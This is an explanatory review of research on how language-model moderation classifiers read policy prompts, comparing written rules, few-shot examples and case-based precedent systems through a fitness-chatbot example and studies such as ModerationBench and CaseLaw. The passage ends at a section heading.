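The last column of the table stays at 1 percent because the complaints would have led the company to choose dose questions whether the boundary was broad or narrow. The examples are equally probable on both readings, so they give no reason to prefer one. Psychologists call it strong sampling when examples are chosen at random from within a category, and weak sampling when they are chosen for a reason unrelated to the category's boundary. Fernbach (2006), in *Sampling Assumptions and the Size Principle in Property Induction*, found that people followed the size principle more often when strong sampling was explicit than when sampling was weak or unspecified, though not consistently.

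A policy prompt rarely explains how the operator picked its examples, and even a small doubt about this can remove most of the evidence for a narrow reading. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that the company drew its three examples at random and a 10 percent chance that it chose them because of complaints about doses. The probability of seeing these examples is then 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 1, or about 0.1, on the broad reading, and 1 on the narrow one. The probability of the narrow reading falls from 91 to 9 percent, because complaints are a much more likely explanation for the examples than a one-in-a-thousand coincidence.

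The same examples can favour the broad reading if the company chose them by a different method. If it followed OpenAI's advice to choose examples near the decision boundary, it may have included dose questions because they are among the mildest requests it still wants to flag. A question about an infected rash would then be a clearer case of medical advice, with a stronger reason to label it FLAG.

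The fitness company could add a sentence to its prompt saying that the examples come from recent complaints and do not limit the rule. Models may need training to use such a sentence well. *When Context Misleads* (2026) proposes a training method in which the same question appears in some cases with examples of a rule that applies to it, and in others with examples of a rule that does not, perhaps because that rule is private, hypothetical or not yet in use. The model has to work out from the surrounding wording whether the rule applies. The company's problem is different, because its rule does apply and the model has to judge how far it extends beyond the examples.

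### Choosing examples in order to teach

People choose differently when they want somebody to learn from what they show. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2026), in *Showing versus Doing*, a paper first presented in 2016, use the concept of even numbers to explain why. The sets {2, 2, 2} and {2, 18, 202} both contain only even numbers, and a random draw with replacement is equally likely to produce either. But a learner who sees only 2s will probably conclude that the concept is the number 2. A good teacher chooses examples that rule out such mistakes:

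P(teacher shows d | h) ∝ P(learner infers h | d)^α

Here d is a set of examples, h is the concept the teacher has in mind, and α measures how carefully the teacher chooses. If α is 0, the teacher chooses at random. As α grows, the teacher increasingly favours the set that gives the learner the best chance of inferring h.

Ho and colleagues tested the idea with 60 people who moved through a grid to one of three goals. Some had only to reach the goal, while others knew that a partner would watch their moves to learn where the goal was. Those with a partner took a route that made their destination clear early in an average of 1.82 out of 3 trials, compared with 1.05 for the others. In a second experiment, each colour of tile was either safe or penalised. People just completing the task took efficient routes, whereas those teaching wandered across several safe colours and sometimes looped between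 them. A standard algorithm that infers goals from behaviour was more accurate when given the teaching routes.

Suppose the fitness company wants to flag all medical questions and is choosing between the three dose questions and a mixed set about a dose, a rash and chest pain. A learner who assumes the examples were chosen at random would give the broad reading a probability of 9 percent after the dose questions and 100 percent after the mixed set. By the formula with α = 1, the company would then choose the dose questions 0.09/1.09, or 8 percent, of the time. A reader who believes the company chose its examples to teach the whole rule can therefore still treat the dose questions as evidence for the narrow reading.

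However, the teachers in these experiments could teach only through their moves, whereas the fitness company has also written a rule. The company may expect the rule to convey the general policy and use its examples to clarify a point the rule leaves unclear, such as whether everyday painkillers count. The lack of a rash question among the examples would then be weak evidence about whether the policy covers rashes.

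### ALLOW examples and contrasting pairs

An example with the other label can separate the readings more directly. Suppose the company adds "Does this rash look infected?" with the label ALLOW. The prompt is then consistent only under the narrow reading. If the company labelled the message according to its policy, the label is evidence for that reading regardless of why the company chose the message.

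If 5 percent of the company's labels are mistakes, an ALLOW label on the rash question has a probability of 95 percent on the narrow reading and 5 percent on the broad one, so it multiplies the odds in favour of the narrow reading by 19. If the dose examples came from complaints, the label raises the probability of the narrow reading from 1 to 16 percent, and a second independent example of the same kind raises it to 78 percent. A FLAG label on the rash question would instead divide the odds by 19. If the dose examples had already raised the probability of the narrow reading to 91 percent, a FLAG label would lower it to 35 percent.

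An ALLOW example helps clarify a rule's boundary only if plausible readings of the rule would label it differently. "Which shoes are best for a marathon?" would show the model what a permitted message looks like, but it wouldn't help the model choose between the two readings, because both would allow it. Amazon's Bedrock accepts only examples of messages to block, so operators who use it can't add ALLOW examples, but they can vary the blocked examples to avoid suggesting a narrow topic.

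A contrasting pair consists of two nearly identical inputs with opposite labels. The fitness company might use these:

- "Is it safe to run with a sore knee?": ALLOW
- "Is it safe to run with a sore knee after taking ibuprofen?": FLAG

The questions share the knee, the running and the word "safe", so only the ibuprofen could explain the difference in labels.

Suppose the label depends on one of eight yes-or-no features, and the model does not know which. Two unrelated messages with opposite labels must differ in the feature that decides the label, and each of the other seven has an even chance of differing too. On average, 4.5 features could still be the deciding one after one pair of messages, and 2.75 after two. If the two messages differ in only one feature, a single pair identifies the deciding feature.

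Real policies are more complicated. The knee pair shows that ibuprofen matters in a question about running, but not whether vitamins would matter too, or whether ibuprofen matters in a question about sleep. OpenAI's two Benadryl questions do not show whether a vaguer hint of the challenge would change the label.

### Early tests on ambiguous tasks

*Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models* (Tamkin, Handa and colleagues, 2022) introduces AmbiBench, a benchmark in which each sentence has two features that could determine its label. For example, "The researcher is in the museum" might have the label X and "The bear is in the meadow" the label Y. X could stand for a human or for an indoor location. The model then has to label a sentence that has only one of these features, such as "The researcher is in the meadow".

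In the first experiment, models and people saw two ambiguous examples with an instruction that either named the relevant feature or withheld it. When the instruction withheld the feature, people and many of the models were right about half the time, as expected from guessing. The exception was a task about negation, where people got every answer right without being told that negation mattered. When the instruction named the feature, people got every answer right on five of the six tasks. Two OpenAI models, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, came close, but the others did poorly, including the original GPT-3. Large models trained on human feedback could therefore use a clear rule to interpret ambiguous examples, but size alone was not enough.

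A second experiment used up to 20 examples and no informative instruction. If the two features vary independently, each example after the first has an even chance of separating them, so after five examples an ideal learner would still be unsure only 6 percent of the time. The text-davinci-002 model did better than the human participants, but every model did much worse than an ideal learner would. Tamkin and colleagues caution that the participants may have tired or lost concentration.

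They then fine-tuned the original GPT-3 on 272 prompts with ambiguous examples from four of the tasks. The fine-tuned model matched text-davinci-002 on the other two tasks. Fine-tuning on similar prompts without the ambiguity did not improve performance, which suggests that models can learn to resolve ambiguity if they are trained on ambiguous examples.

*Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (Si, Friedman and colleagues, 2023) examines which feature a model uses when the examples fit two equally well. In one prompt, positive film reviews were labelled 1 and negative restaurant reviews were labelled 0. The researchers then tested the model on reviews where sentiment and topic pointed to different labels, such as positive restaurant reviews. Both GPT-3 models showed a strong bias towards sentiment over the other features. On a dataset of toxic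 comments, they showed no clear bias towards either toxicity or features such as the religion mentioned or the comment's length.

Si and colleagues then tried to steer the models towards the less usual feature. In separate tests, they wrote an instruction naming it, used label names that described it, added an explanation to each example, and replaced half of the 16 examples with ones that fit only the intended feature.

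The table shows results for text-davinci-002 on MultiNLI, where the usual task, as in e-SNLI, is to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Each figure is the percentage of answers that matched the intended feature on inputs where the usual task called for the opposite label, so 50 means no preference between the two.

| Intended feature | Ambiguous examples only | Instruction | Label names | Explanations | Half the examples decisive |
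|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government text or fiction | 29 | 71 | 96 | 76 | 66 |
| Government text or telephone call | 40 | 81 | 98 | 91 | 85 |
| Negation in the second sentence | 35 | 63 | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Length of the second sentence | 27 | 34 | 23 | 54 | 40 |
| Words shared by the sentences | 39 | 35 | 36 | 42 | 52 |

If the labels were reliable, an ideal learner would need only one decisive example. But when the intended feature was negation or length, text-davinci-002 still mostly judged whether one sentence followed from the other, even with eight such examples. Topic was much easier to teach. The fitness company's narrow reading is a boundary between topics, so these results suggest that a model could adopt it fairly easily.

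Across all the datasets, an instruction raised the average share of text-davinci-002's answers that matched the less usual feature from 31 to 55 percent. It lowered the original GPT-3's share from 47 to 45 percent. Si and colleagues ran these tests in January 2023, and both models are now obsolete.

### Decision boundaries in newer models

Confavreux, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing the Learning Dynamics of In-Context Learning and Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, showed the whole boundary that a model infers. Each input was a pair of whole numbers from 0 to 99, and a straight line divided the pairs into two classes with the meaningless names "Baz" and "Rud". The researchers gave the model labelled pairs but no rule, then mapped its answers to all 10,000 possible inputs.

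The maps showed two biases, especially when there were few examples. Llama 3 with 8 billion weights tended to give the same label to inputs that shared a number with an example, which produced stripes along the rows and columns. Its boundary also tended towards the diagonal, as if the task were to decide which number is larger. The boundary was too steep when the true line was at 30 degrees and too shallow when the true line was at 60 degrees. Both biases were still detectable with 200 examples of each class. They also appeared in Qwen and Gemma models, some of which were newer and larger than Llama and several of which were less accurate.

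Fine-tuning the same model on the same examples gave similar accuracy but a weaker tendency towards the diagonal. When adjectives from "Abysmal" to "Amazing" replaced the numbers, the model learned more slowly and both tendencies were weaker. The experiments covered models of up to 27 billion weights, and none of the prompts stated a rule that could have corrected the boundary.

When the examples strictly alternated between the classes, Llama stopped using the numbers and gave every new input the label that came next in the sequence, even inputs that were in the prompt with the other label. Longer repeating patterns had little or no effect. An operator who writes contrasting pairs in the order FLAG, ALLOW, FLAG, ALLOW creates the same alternation, so mixing the order would be safer.

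*Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (Tong, Zeng and Zhang, October 2026) compares ambiguous examples with "identifying" ones. In its illustration, "Japan: Tokyo" and "France: Paris" could show either capitals or largest cities, and the two rules give different answers for the United States. "Australia: Sydney" and "Turkey: Istanbul" fit only largest cities.

In their theory, the error falls roughly as e^(−αN), where N is the number of examples and α is the average evidence each example provides against the closest competing rule. If the competing rules agree on every example and the choice of inputs carries no information, α is zero, and adding examples does not reduce the error.

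In *Demonstrations, CoT, and Prompting* (March 2026), Tong and colleagues tested this on Qwen3 models with two tasks, naming a sport for a country and naming a person. The test questions were the same in both conditions. The table gives the accuracy of the larger model, which has 235 billion weights.

| Examples | Sport, ambiguous | Sport, identifying | Person, ambiguous | Person, identifying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
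| 2 | 26.5% | 42.1% | 71.3% | 94.0% |
| 4 | 26.7% | 54.2% | 70.8% | 93.1% |
| 8 | 20.2% | 60.2% | 64.8% | 84.5% |

Identifying examples worked better than ambiguous ones in every comparison. On both tasks, two identifying examples gave higher accuracy than eight ambiguous ones. As examples were added, the gap widened on the sport task but narrowed slightly on the person task, where both kinds of example worked less well at eight than at two. Tong and colleagues nonetheless write that the gap generally widens.

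The scoring also treats only one rule as correct, so a model that infers another from the ambiguous examples gets no credit, even if its answer fits everything in the prompt. The identifying sport examples were distinctive national or traditional sports, so they may also have shown the model what kind of answer to give.

Another experiment controlled how many of the examples identified the rule. Small Transformers (the type of network behind most language models) had to infer whether examples showed addition, subtraction or multiplication, with results that wrap around after 16. The input (0, 0) gives 0 under all three operations, so it does not help identify the right one. When a quarter of the examples identified the operation, an exact Bayesian calculation assigned 8 percent probability to the wrong operations after eight examples. The networks' average error was 45 percent after eight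 examples and 5 percent after 64. Although they were trained on this kind of task, the networks needed many more examples than the Bayesian calculation.

### Written rules alongside ambiguous examples

Few published tests combine a written rule with ambiguous examples. The instruction experiments by Tamkin and colleagues and by Si and colleagues come closest, but their informative instructions name exactly the feature that should decide the label. An operator's rule is often less precise, so the examples may influence how a model interprets a phrase such as "medical advice".

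Tong and colleagues include a toy version in which every example is (0, 0) with the answer 0, so only the instruction identifies the operation. They trained small Transformers on prompts with several independent instructions, some of them copied more than once. The networks responded more as the number of different instructions grew, while extra copies had no reliable effect. But the response was tiny, about 0.0003 log-odds units for each different instruction, whereas exact inference would give more than 1. The instructions were also artificial codes, so the experiment is weak evidence about how a language model reads a paragraph of policy.

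*Masked IRL* (2025) uses a language model to interpret a vague instruction and a demonstration together. A person tells a robot to "stay away" without specifying from what, and demonstrates a movement. GPT-5 receives the instruction, the demonstration and the shortest path between the same two points. It then suggests clearer instructions that would explain why the person did not take the shortest path, and lists all of them if several fit. The shortest path shows what the person would probably have done without the instruction, a comparison that a list of FLAG examples lacks.

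Researchers could test the size principle directly in policy classification by keeping the rule "Flag any request for medical advice" fixed and adding one, three or ten FLAG examples about drug doses. They would then count how often the model flags questions about rashes, injuries and other medical topics. Some prompts would describe the examples as a random sample, some would describe them as recent complaints, and some would give no explanation. A model that follows the size principle would flag fewer of the other questions as dose examples accumulate, but only when it has reason to think the sample is random. If the number of flags fell equally in all three versions, the model would be copying the topic of the examples regardless of how the operator chose them.

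## Rule-based and case-based classification compared

An operator that has moderated a service for some time usually has both a written policy and a record of past decisions, and it can build a classifier on either. A rule-based classifier receives the policy and applies it to each new item. A case-based classifier receives past decisions, often the ones most similar to the new item, and decides the new item the same way. Of four published comparisons, one found the two approaches equally accurate, one found the rule-based approach more accurate, and two found the case-based approach much more accurate.

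### Rules and examples on Bluesky

Majumdar and colleagues compared the two approaches in September 2026 on ModerationBench, a set of 4,000 Bluesky posts split equally among four types: random posts, posts that Bluesky's moderation service had labelled, unlabelled posts that closely resemble the labelled ones, and posts from verified organisations such as universities and news outlets. Two of the researchers independently judged every post against Bluesky's label definitions, and a third settled the disagreements they could not resolve. The researchers found 84 percent of the labelled posts unsafe, 35 percent of the similar ones, 2.7 percent of the random ones and none of the organisations' posts.

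Every rule-based prompt contained short definitions of the labels, 242 words in all. The researchers then added either Bluesky's community guidelines, which explain the reasons for the policy, or a set of details about what each label covers and excludes, or both. Bluesky does not publish its human moderators' instructions, so the researchers took many of the details from the documentation for Hive, the commercial image classifier that Bluesky uses.

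The details helped most, raising F1 by up to 25 percent and roughly halving the share of posts that models flagged. For example, the definition of "rude" covers crude language "without constructive purpose", which could include swearing about the weather. The details exempt crude language directed at a situation or an object instead of a person, which a model can't know from the definition alone.

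The example-based prompts contained ten posts for each of nine unsafe labels and ten safe posts. The unsafe examples had labels from Bluesky's own past decisions, and the safe ones came from the verified organisations. The researchers chose the examples in three ways:

- Random examples were drawn by chance from the posts with each label.
- Prototypical examples were the ten posts closest to the average of all posts with that label, as measured by the numerical representations used for retrieval.
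- Contextual examples were the ten posts under each label that most resembled the new post, so they changed with every input.

Prototypical examples worked best for most models. The table compares them with the full written policy on the random posts.

| Model | Guidance | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Full policy | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Examples | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.59 |
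| Gemma 4 (31B) | Full policy | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| Gemma 4 (31B) | Examples | 0.31 | 0.92 | 0.47 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | Full policy | 0.31 | 0.58 | 0.41 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | Examples | 0.27 | 0.88 | 0.42 |

The near-tie at the top depends on very few posts. The main text gives the share of random posts that were unsafe as 2.7 percent, but an appendix gives 2.4 percent, and the recall figures fit a total of 24 unsafe posts. If there were 24, Gemini caught 16 of them in both conditions, with 13 false alarms under the written policy and 14 with examples, so the difference between 0.60 and 0.59 comes from a single post.

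The other two models had similar F1 scores with the policy and with examples, but they behaved very differently. By the same count, Gemma caught 16 unsafe posts with the policy and 22 with examples, while its false alarms rose from 22 to about 48. GPT-5.6 went from 14 unsafe posts caught to 21, and from 31 false alarms to about 56. An operator that sends flagged posts to human reviewers might prefer the examples, while one that removes posts automatically might prefer the policy.

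Part of Gemma's increase may come from the test procedure. A hundred examples with images did not fit in the open models' memory, so the researchers asked these models three questions, about sexual, graphic and hostile content, and treated a post as unsafe if any answer was unsafe. This gives a model three chances to wrongly flag a safe post. However, the researchers describe this procedure only for the open models, and GPT-5.6 shifted in the same direction.

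Contextual examples produced many more false positives. Across ten models, the false-positive rate on random posts was 13.6 percent with prototypical examples, 17.2 percent with random ones and 28.7 percent with contextual ones. Llama 4 flagged 49 percent of the random posts when given contextual examples. Many of the errors involved the label "rude", for which false positives rose from 523 with prototypical examples to 1,247 with contextual ones. Majumdar and colleagues suggest that the similar examples led models to match superficial wording or visual cues.

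The retrieval method probably contributed. For every label, the software retrieved the ten posts most similar to the new one, so the prompt for even a harmless post included 90 violations chosen for their resemblance to it. The ten safe examples came from organisations, whose posts rarely look like casual conversation. Mishra and colleagues, who found that retrieved examples helped, took the nearest items regardless of label, so the examples retrieved for a harmless post would mostly be harmless too.

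The example-based prompts also contained rules. Majumdar and colleagues kept the label definitions and left out only the guidelines and details, to save space. *ModerationPrompts*, a public collection that includes prompts for the same Bluesky labels, also lists its few-shot prompt as basic definitions plus examples. The test therefore compares adding examples to the definitions with adding guidelines and details to them. It does not show how well examples work without any rules, or whether adding them to the full policy would help.

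Models trained specifically for moderation did not use the written policy better than general-purpose models. Given Bluesky's policy, Llama Guard 4, which Meta trained on a fixed list of harms, had an F1 of 0.24 on the random posts, compared with 0.44 for the general-purpose Llama 4. Shieldstral, a small model trained to accept any policy, scored 0.13, while a larger general-purpose Mistral model scored 0.35. Shieldstral answered ten separate questions about each post, so it had many chances to flag it wrongly.

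### Precedents that bind the classifier

In ModerationBench, the examples were only advice, and the model could label the new post however it liked. Chen and Zhang (2025), in *Case Law Grounding*, tested a stricter method in which past decisions determine the answer. It has three steps:

1. Software retrieves the 15 past cases most similar to the new one.
2. A language model sees the new case next to one past case and its decision, and answers whether the past case is relevant. It repeats this for each of the 15.
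3. Software returns the most common decision among the relevant cases. If there is a tie, or if the model found nothing relevant, the closest case decides.

The language model never labels the new case. Suppose the fitness company uses this method and a customer asks about running with a sore ankle. If the model marks five past messages as relevant, and the company labelled four of them ALLOW and one FLAG, the label is ALLOW, even if the model would have classified the question as a request for medical advice.

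Chen and Zhang compared this method with a prompt in which the same model, GPT-4 Turbo, read written guidelines, assessed whether each one applied and then decided. The two tasks were to predict whether a Reddit community's moderators had kept or removed a comment, and to predict how toxic a group of people had rated a post on a scale from 1 to 5. They also recruited people from similar groups to carry out both methods by hand. The table shows the accuracy with precedents minus the accuracy with guidelines, in percentage points.

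| Group | Language model | Human participants |
|---|---|---|
| r/Games | 32.9 | 16.0 |
| r/Coronavirus | 23.9 | 23.3 |
| r/AmItheAsshole | 10.6 (not significant) | 3.3 (not significant) |
| Raters who had seen toxic posts but not been targeted | 23.6 | 16.7 |
| Raters who had been targeted | 20.8 | 19.1 |

r/AmItheAsshole, where people ask strangers to judge their conflicts, was the exception in both versions. Chen and Zhang suggest that its moderators tolerate ambiguous posts, so there was less for precedents to clarify.

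The experiment with human participants also tested whether the precedents had to be binding. After selecting the relevant cases, each participant made a final decision and was free to ignore those cases. In the four groups where binding precedents beat the guidelines, these free decisions were not significantly more accurate than decisions made from the guidelines. Most participants could evidently pick out useful precedents but then lost the benefit by relying on their own judgement. On r/AmItheAsshole, however, free decisions beat the guidelines by 20 points, while binding precedents brought no significant gain.

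Chen and Zhang did not run the non-binding version with the language model, because the precedents would not all fit in its context window. Their results therefore do not show what an operator would gain by pasting 15 past decisions into a policy prompt, where the model can disregard them. The human samples were also small, with 10 comments from r/Coronavirus, 20 from r/Games and 30 from r/AmItheAsshole.

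Accuracy levelled off at about three retrieved cases for the raters who had not been targeted and at about five for r/Coronavirus, but was still rising at ten for r/Games. Results were erratic with only one or three cases because a single misleading case could decide the answer.

### Voting without any rule text

Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) go further in *CaseLaw* and remove the language model from the decision. Most of them work at Xiaohongshu, the Chinese social network known in English as RedNote, and they built their system for posts that set men and women against each other. Moderators there classify such posts as safe, low risk, medium risk or high risk.

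The system first uses a model called NoteCap to convert a post into a structured summary, which contains six to eight suspicious phrases from the post, a statement of its main claim, its topic and its type of expression. Software then takes a nearest-neighbour vote among the 16 most similar cases in a library of past decisions. Each case votes only if its similarity to the post reaches that case's own threshold, a condition that ordinary nearest-neighbour voting doesn't have. Average similarity breaks ties. If no case reaches its threshold, the post goes to a human reviewer.

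The thresholds keep subtle cases from voting too often. A post that is hostile only by implication may closely resemble many harmless ones, so the researchers give it a high threshold. They set each threshold by checking how it changes the number of violations caught and false alarms on a separate set of posts.

To test the system, Lu and colleagues used 40,000 posts for training, 5,000 for validation and 5,000 for the test. They also simulated a change of policy by adding four exemptions. One covers factual discussion of a particular individual that does not generalise to a whole gender. The exemptions changed the labels of 10,000 of the 50,000 posts, across all three sets. The table gives each method's recall, averaged over the four risk levels. Average precision was similar.

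| Method | Basis for the decision | Original policy | After the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaseLaw | Votes of similar cases | 83.9% | 82.8% |
| Class-RAG | Trained model, policy and retrieved cases | 78.6% | 66.1% |
| Fine-tuning | Model trained on past decisions and policy | 76.6% | 65.6% |
| Fixed few-shot | Retrieved cases that keep their old labels | 64.9% | 53.8% |
| Llama Guard | Its own safety categories | 58.8% | 50.1% |
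| Zero-shot | Written policy only | 49.8% | 46.1% |

The figures under the original policy are a fairer comparison than those after the policy changed. For the second test, the researchers updated the labels in CaseLaw's library but deliberately left the old ones in the few-shot library. They also say they used the exemption rules only to construct the test, so it is unclear whether the zero-shot model's policy text included them.

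A rough calculation suggests that some of the other methods had little information about the change. A classifier without that information would be as accurate as before on the 80 percent of posts whose labels stayed the same, and would get most of the others wrong. For the fine-tuned model, 80 percent of 76.6 is about 61, and a few lucky answers on the relabelled posts would bring the score close to the observed 65.6. The same reasoning fits Class-RAG, although its library can be edited. The test shows that relabelling cases works, but it is poor evidence that rules or trained models cannot adapt.

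The written-policy baseline may also have been weak. On CoPro, a public collection of prompts in five categories including sexual content, hate and violence, the zero-shot model identified on average only 52 percent of the items in each category. Capable models should be able to tell these categories apart fairly easily, so the wording of the prompt may have been part of the problem. The four risk levels are harder to convey in words because they differ mainly in degree. A low-risk post is "restrained in tone", while a medium-risk one has "a clear antagonistic tendency". Past decisions can show where the boundary between them lies.

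The performance of case-based classification depends heavily on the size and composition of the library. The average F1 was 64.0 percent with 1,000 cases, 72.3 percent with 5,000 and 83.8 percent with 40,000. When one label had eight times as many cases as another, F1 fell to 69.3 percent, because common labels received more votes simply for being common. An operator therefore should not match the proportions of labels in the library to those in its traffic. If 2.7 percent of posts are unsafe, a representative library would have 36 safe cases for every unsafe one.

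Near-copies also lower accuracy. When they made up 75 percent of the library, F1 fell to 69.5 percent. CaseLaw gives each eligible case one full vote, even when cases repeat one another.

The method that Lu and colleagues call "training-free" avoids training only for later changes of policy. They trained NoteCap on 100,000 annotated posts, and much of the system's accuracy comes from NoteCap. In a simpler test with two labels, the system recognised 88 percent of safe posts when it used NoteCap's summaries and 69 percent when it compared the original posts directly. NoteCap also selects phrases by their apparent relevance to a possible risk, so its summaries already reflect a judgement about what matters before the system takes a vote among cases.

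### Rules that a model drafts from the web

In one comparison, written rules clearly beat examples. In *Open-Domain Safety Policy Construction*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) built Deep Policy Research, a system that drafts a policy from a short definition. A language model proposes web searches, extracts rules from the results, removes duplicates and contradictions, and groups the rules into sections. The system then checks the draft for gaps and searches again.

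The researchers tested two small models with the finished policies on five categories from OpenAI's 2022 moderation dataset. The table shows the average F1.

| Guidance | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Short definition | 0.752 | 0.810 |
| Six random examples | 0.707 | 0.741 |
| OpenAI's general research agent | 0.776 | 0.800 |
| Deep Policy Research | 0.792 | 0.831 |

The generated rules outperformed the examples in nine of the ten combinations of model and category. But this was a weak test of examples, since three safe and three unsafe posts can illustrate only a small part of a category such as harassment. On average, the examples did worse than even the short definition. A larger set, or examples chosen for their similarity to each input, might have done better.

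A second test compared rules from the web with an expert-written policy for reviewing advertisements. The policy belongs to Taboola, an advertising company whose staff took part in the research. The researchers replaced one section of the policy at a time with a generated one and measured F1 in that area. For exploitative advertisements, the generated section scored 0.908 and the expert one 0.920. For financial claims, the scores were 0.597 and 0.833. Wu and colleagues explain that the financial section relies on Taboola's own compliance language and detailed conventions for disclaimers, which a web search is unlikely to find.

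### Where the reference labels come from

The results may conflict because the labels that count as correct were produced in different ways. If people produced them by applying a written rule, a classifier given that rule has the same information they had, so rules should work better. If the labels record a community's own judgements, past judgements may be a better guide than any document, so precedents should work better. The table compares this explanation with the four studies and the results of Mishra and colleagues.

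| Study | Who made the reference labels | Past decisions given to the classifier | More accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majumdar and colleagues | Researchers applying Bluesky's definitions | 100 per post, made by Bluesky | Tie |
| Wu and colleagues | Annotators using OpenAI's categories | 6 chosen at random | Rules |
| Chen and Zhang | Community moderators and groups of raters | 15 similar ones from the same source | Cases |
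| Lu and colleagues | Moderators applying a written policy | 16 similar ones from the same source | Cases |
| Mishra and colleagues | Coders applying a codebook | 8 to 20 similar ones from the same source | Cases |

The first three rows fit the explanation at least loosely, but the last two contradict it. Xiaohongshu's moderators and the political scientists' coders both worked from written rules, and similar past decisions still predicted their labels better than the rules did.

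The results in the table are better explained by where the past decisions came from and how the examples were chosen. Past decisions did well when they came from the same people or process as the reference labels and the classifier could look up similar ones. They did worse than written rules when there were only six random examples, and matched them when the decisions came from a different source. Five studies with different models and tasks cannot establish this explanation, but it is plausible because people who apply a rule have to settle questions it leaves open, and their labels reflect their answers even if nobody adds them to the rule.

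The ModerationBench researchers, for example, judged 100 posts as a pilot, discussed their disagreements, and wrote a codebook with extra rules for matters such as artistic nudity, figurative threats and political criticism. The models received neither this codebook nor any posts the researchers had labelled. Their examples came from Bluesky, whose decisions the researchers often disagreed with. Those decisions have an F1 of only 0.22 on the random posts, so a model could not score well on the benchmark by following its examples closely. Examples labelled by the researchers might have worked better.

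The guidelines had a different handicap in Chen and Zhang's study, where the classifier got the same ones for both groups of raters. The groups were chosen because earlier work had found that such people rate toxicity differently, so no method based on the guidelines alone could match both groups where they disagreed. The guidelines also could not show how each group used the rating scale, such as whether an ordinary insult is a 2 or a 3, but a few past ratings would show this. The Reddit guidelines were the communities' public rules, and moderators also enforce unwritten norms. Some of the 20- to 30-point advantage therefore reflects how incomplete the guidelines were. Better guidelines might close part of the gap, as the expert section on financial claims did in Taboola's test.

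An operator also does not always want high agreement with past decisions. If a moderator wrongly removed a type of comment for months, a case-based classifier will learn to remove it too, and a test on the same moderator's decisions will count those removals as correct. The operator has to decide whether its past decisions define the standard or are imperfect attempts to apply it.

None of these studies varies both the source of the labels and the guidance given to the classifier. A better test would label the same posts twice, with one group applying a written rule and members of a community judging without one. Researchers would then give a classifier the rule, the first group's past decisions or the community's past decisions, and score each version against both sets of labels. If the origin of the labels matters in itself, the rule should beat the first group's past decisions on that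 group's labels. If it matters more that the guidance and the labels come from the same source, each group's past decisions should do best on its own labels.

### Cost

Examples made classification much more expensive in ModerationBench. The table shows what Majumdar and colleagues paid to classify all 4,000 posts.

| Guidance | Gemini 3.5 Flash | GPT-5.6 Terra |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions only | $26 | $17 |
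| Full policy | $41 | $63 |
| Random examples | $158 | $819 |
| Prototypical examples | $113 | $2,001 |
| Contextual examples | $494 | $2,553 |

With GPT-5.6, the full policy cost about 1.6 cents per post and prototypical examples about 50 cents. Many of the examples contained images, which take far more processing than a page of rules, so the difference would be smaller for a text-only service. Contextual examples cost the most, partly because they change with each post, whereas the system can process fixed examples once and reuse the result. On the researchers' own hardware, Gemma 4 classified about 49 image-and-text posts per minute with the full policy and about 10 with prototypical examples.

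Explicit examples can also trigger the model provider's own filters. Google's service refused 11.4 percent of requests about the posts that Bluesky had moderated when the prompt contained examples, and at most 0.7 percent when it contained written instructions.

Chen and Zhang's method needs 15 short model calls for each decision, while their guideline prompt needs one. CaseLaw doesn't use a language model to make the decision, but it still runs NoteCap on every post. Its largest effort comes before classification, when 20 experienced moderators label the posts from which it draws its cases. A small operator such as the fitness company could write a page of rules in an afternoon but might need years to collect thousands of decided cases.

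### Changing the policy

Suppose the fitness company decides to answer questions about ordinary painkillers. With a rule-based classifier, it adds a sentence to the prompt. With a case-based one, it has to find and relabel the past messages about painkillers, and any it misses will still count toward FLAG.

Lu and colleagues describe how to update the labels in a large library of cases when a rule changes. Moderators write or choose a few posts that the new rule affects, search the library for similar cases, and run a separate keyword search for the people or subjects involved. They then review the results and correct the labels. The simulated policy change affected about 8,000 of the library's 40,000 cases, assuming the relabelled posts were spread evenly across the dataset.

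Editing a rule takes less work than relabelling cases, but the effect is harder to predict. Majumdar and colleagues did not test how models respond to a change of policy. Earlier experiments showed that a model may keep applying the usual meaning of a label when its definition changes, and that old examples in the prompt can outweigh the new text. In a voting system, relabelling a case always changes its vote, but the operator still has to check which posts that vote will affect.

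Cases have an advantage when a violation is new and nobody has described it well. Reviewers can label a few advertisements from a new scam before they know which features define it. In *Google Ads Content Moderation with RAG*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2025) present a system that moderates advertisements by retrieving labelled examples and giving them to a language model with added reasoning. They say it lets Google enforce policy against a new pattern of violations in "O(1) days", or roughly a small, fixed number of days. In the abstract, they also claim better memorisation and generalisation than traditional models, but give no figures.

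### Explaining a decision

A rule-based classifier can cite the policy, and users usually want to see such a citation when a service removes a post. Majumdar and colleagues asked models to quote the passages behind their decisions on posts that Bluesky had moderated. Gemma 4 never cited about half of the policy's 177 rules, and the share was similar for Qwen 3.5.

The two models sometimes cited different passages to justify opposite decisions. One post said of a government, "Kill it with fire!" Gemma labelled the post safe and quoted the passage that permits harsh political criticism, while Qwen labelled it a threat and quoted the ban on inciting violence. Two of the researchers reviewed such disagreements and often disagreed about which decision was better (their kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.27). The models produced their quotations after giving the label, so the quotations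 are weak evidence of how the models decided.

An operator can trace exactly how CaseLaw reached a label, because the label comes from a count of votes. The operator can list the cases that contributed votes, see how similar each one was to the post, and correct any that are mislabelled. Chen and Zhang's method also records which precedents the model marked as relevant, so an auditor can compare two decisions and see where they diverged.

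But a list of similar posts does not show which similarity mattered. If the fitness chatbot declines a question because four of its five nearest cases have the label FLAG, the customer cannot tell whether the problem was the drug, the injury or the word "safe". CaseLaw stores a moderator's written reason with each case, which could help answer this, but the reasons do not affect the vote, so a post can get its label from cases whose reasons do not apply to it.

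## How to read an example that departs from the rule

When a rule and an example disagree, experiments can measure which one a model follows, but which one it should follow depends on what the operator meant by the example. Courts face a similar problem when a statute contains an example that doesn't seem to fit, or when an old decision is hard to reconcile with a written rule, so legal theorists have worked out several answers.

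### Four readings of the sore-knee label

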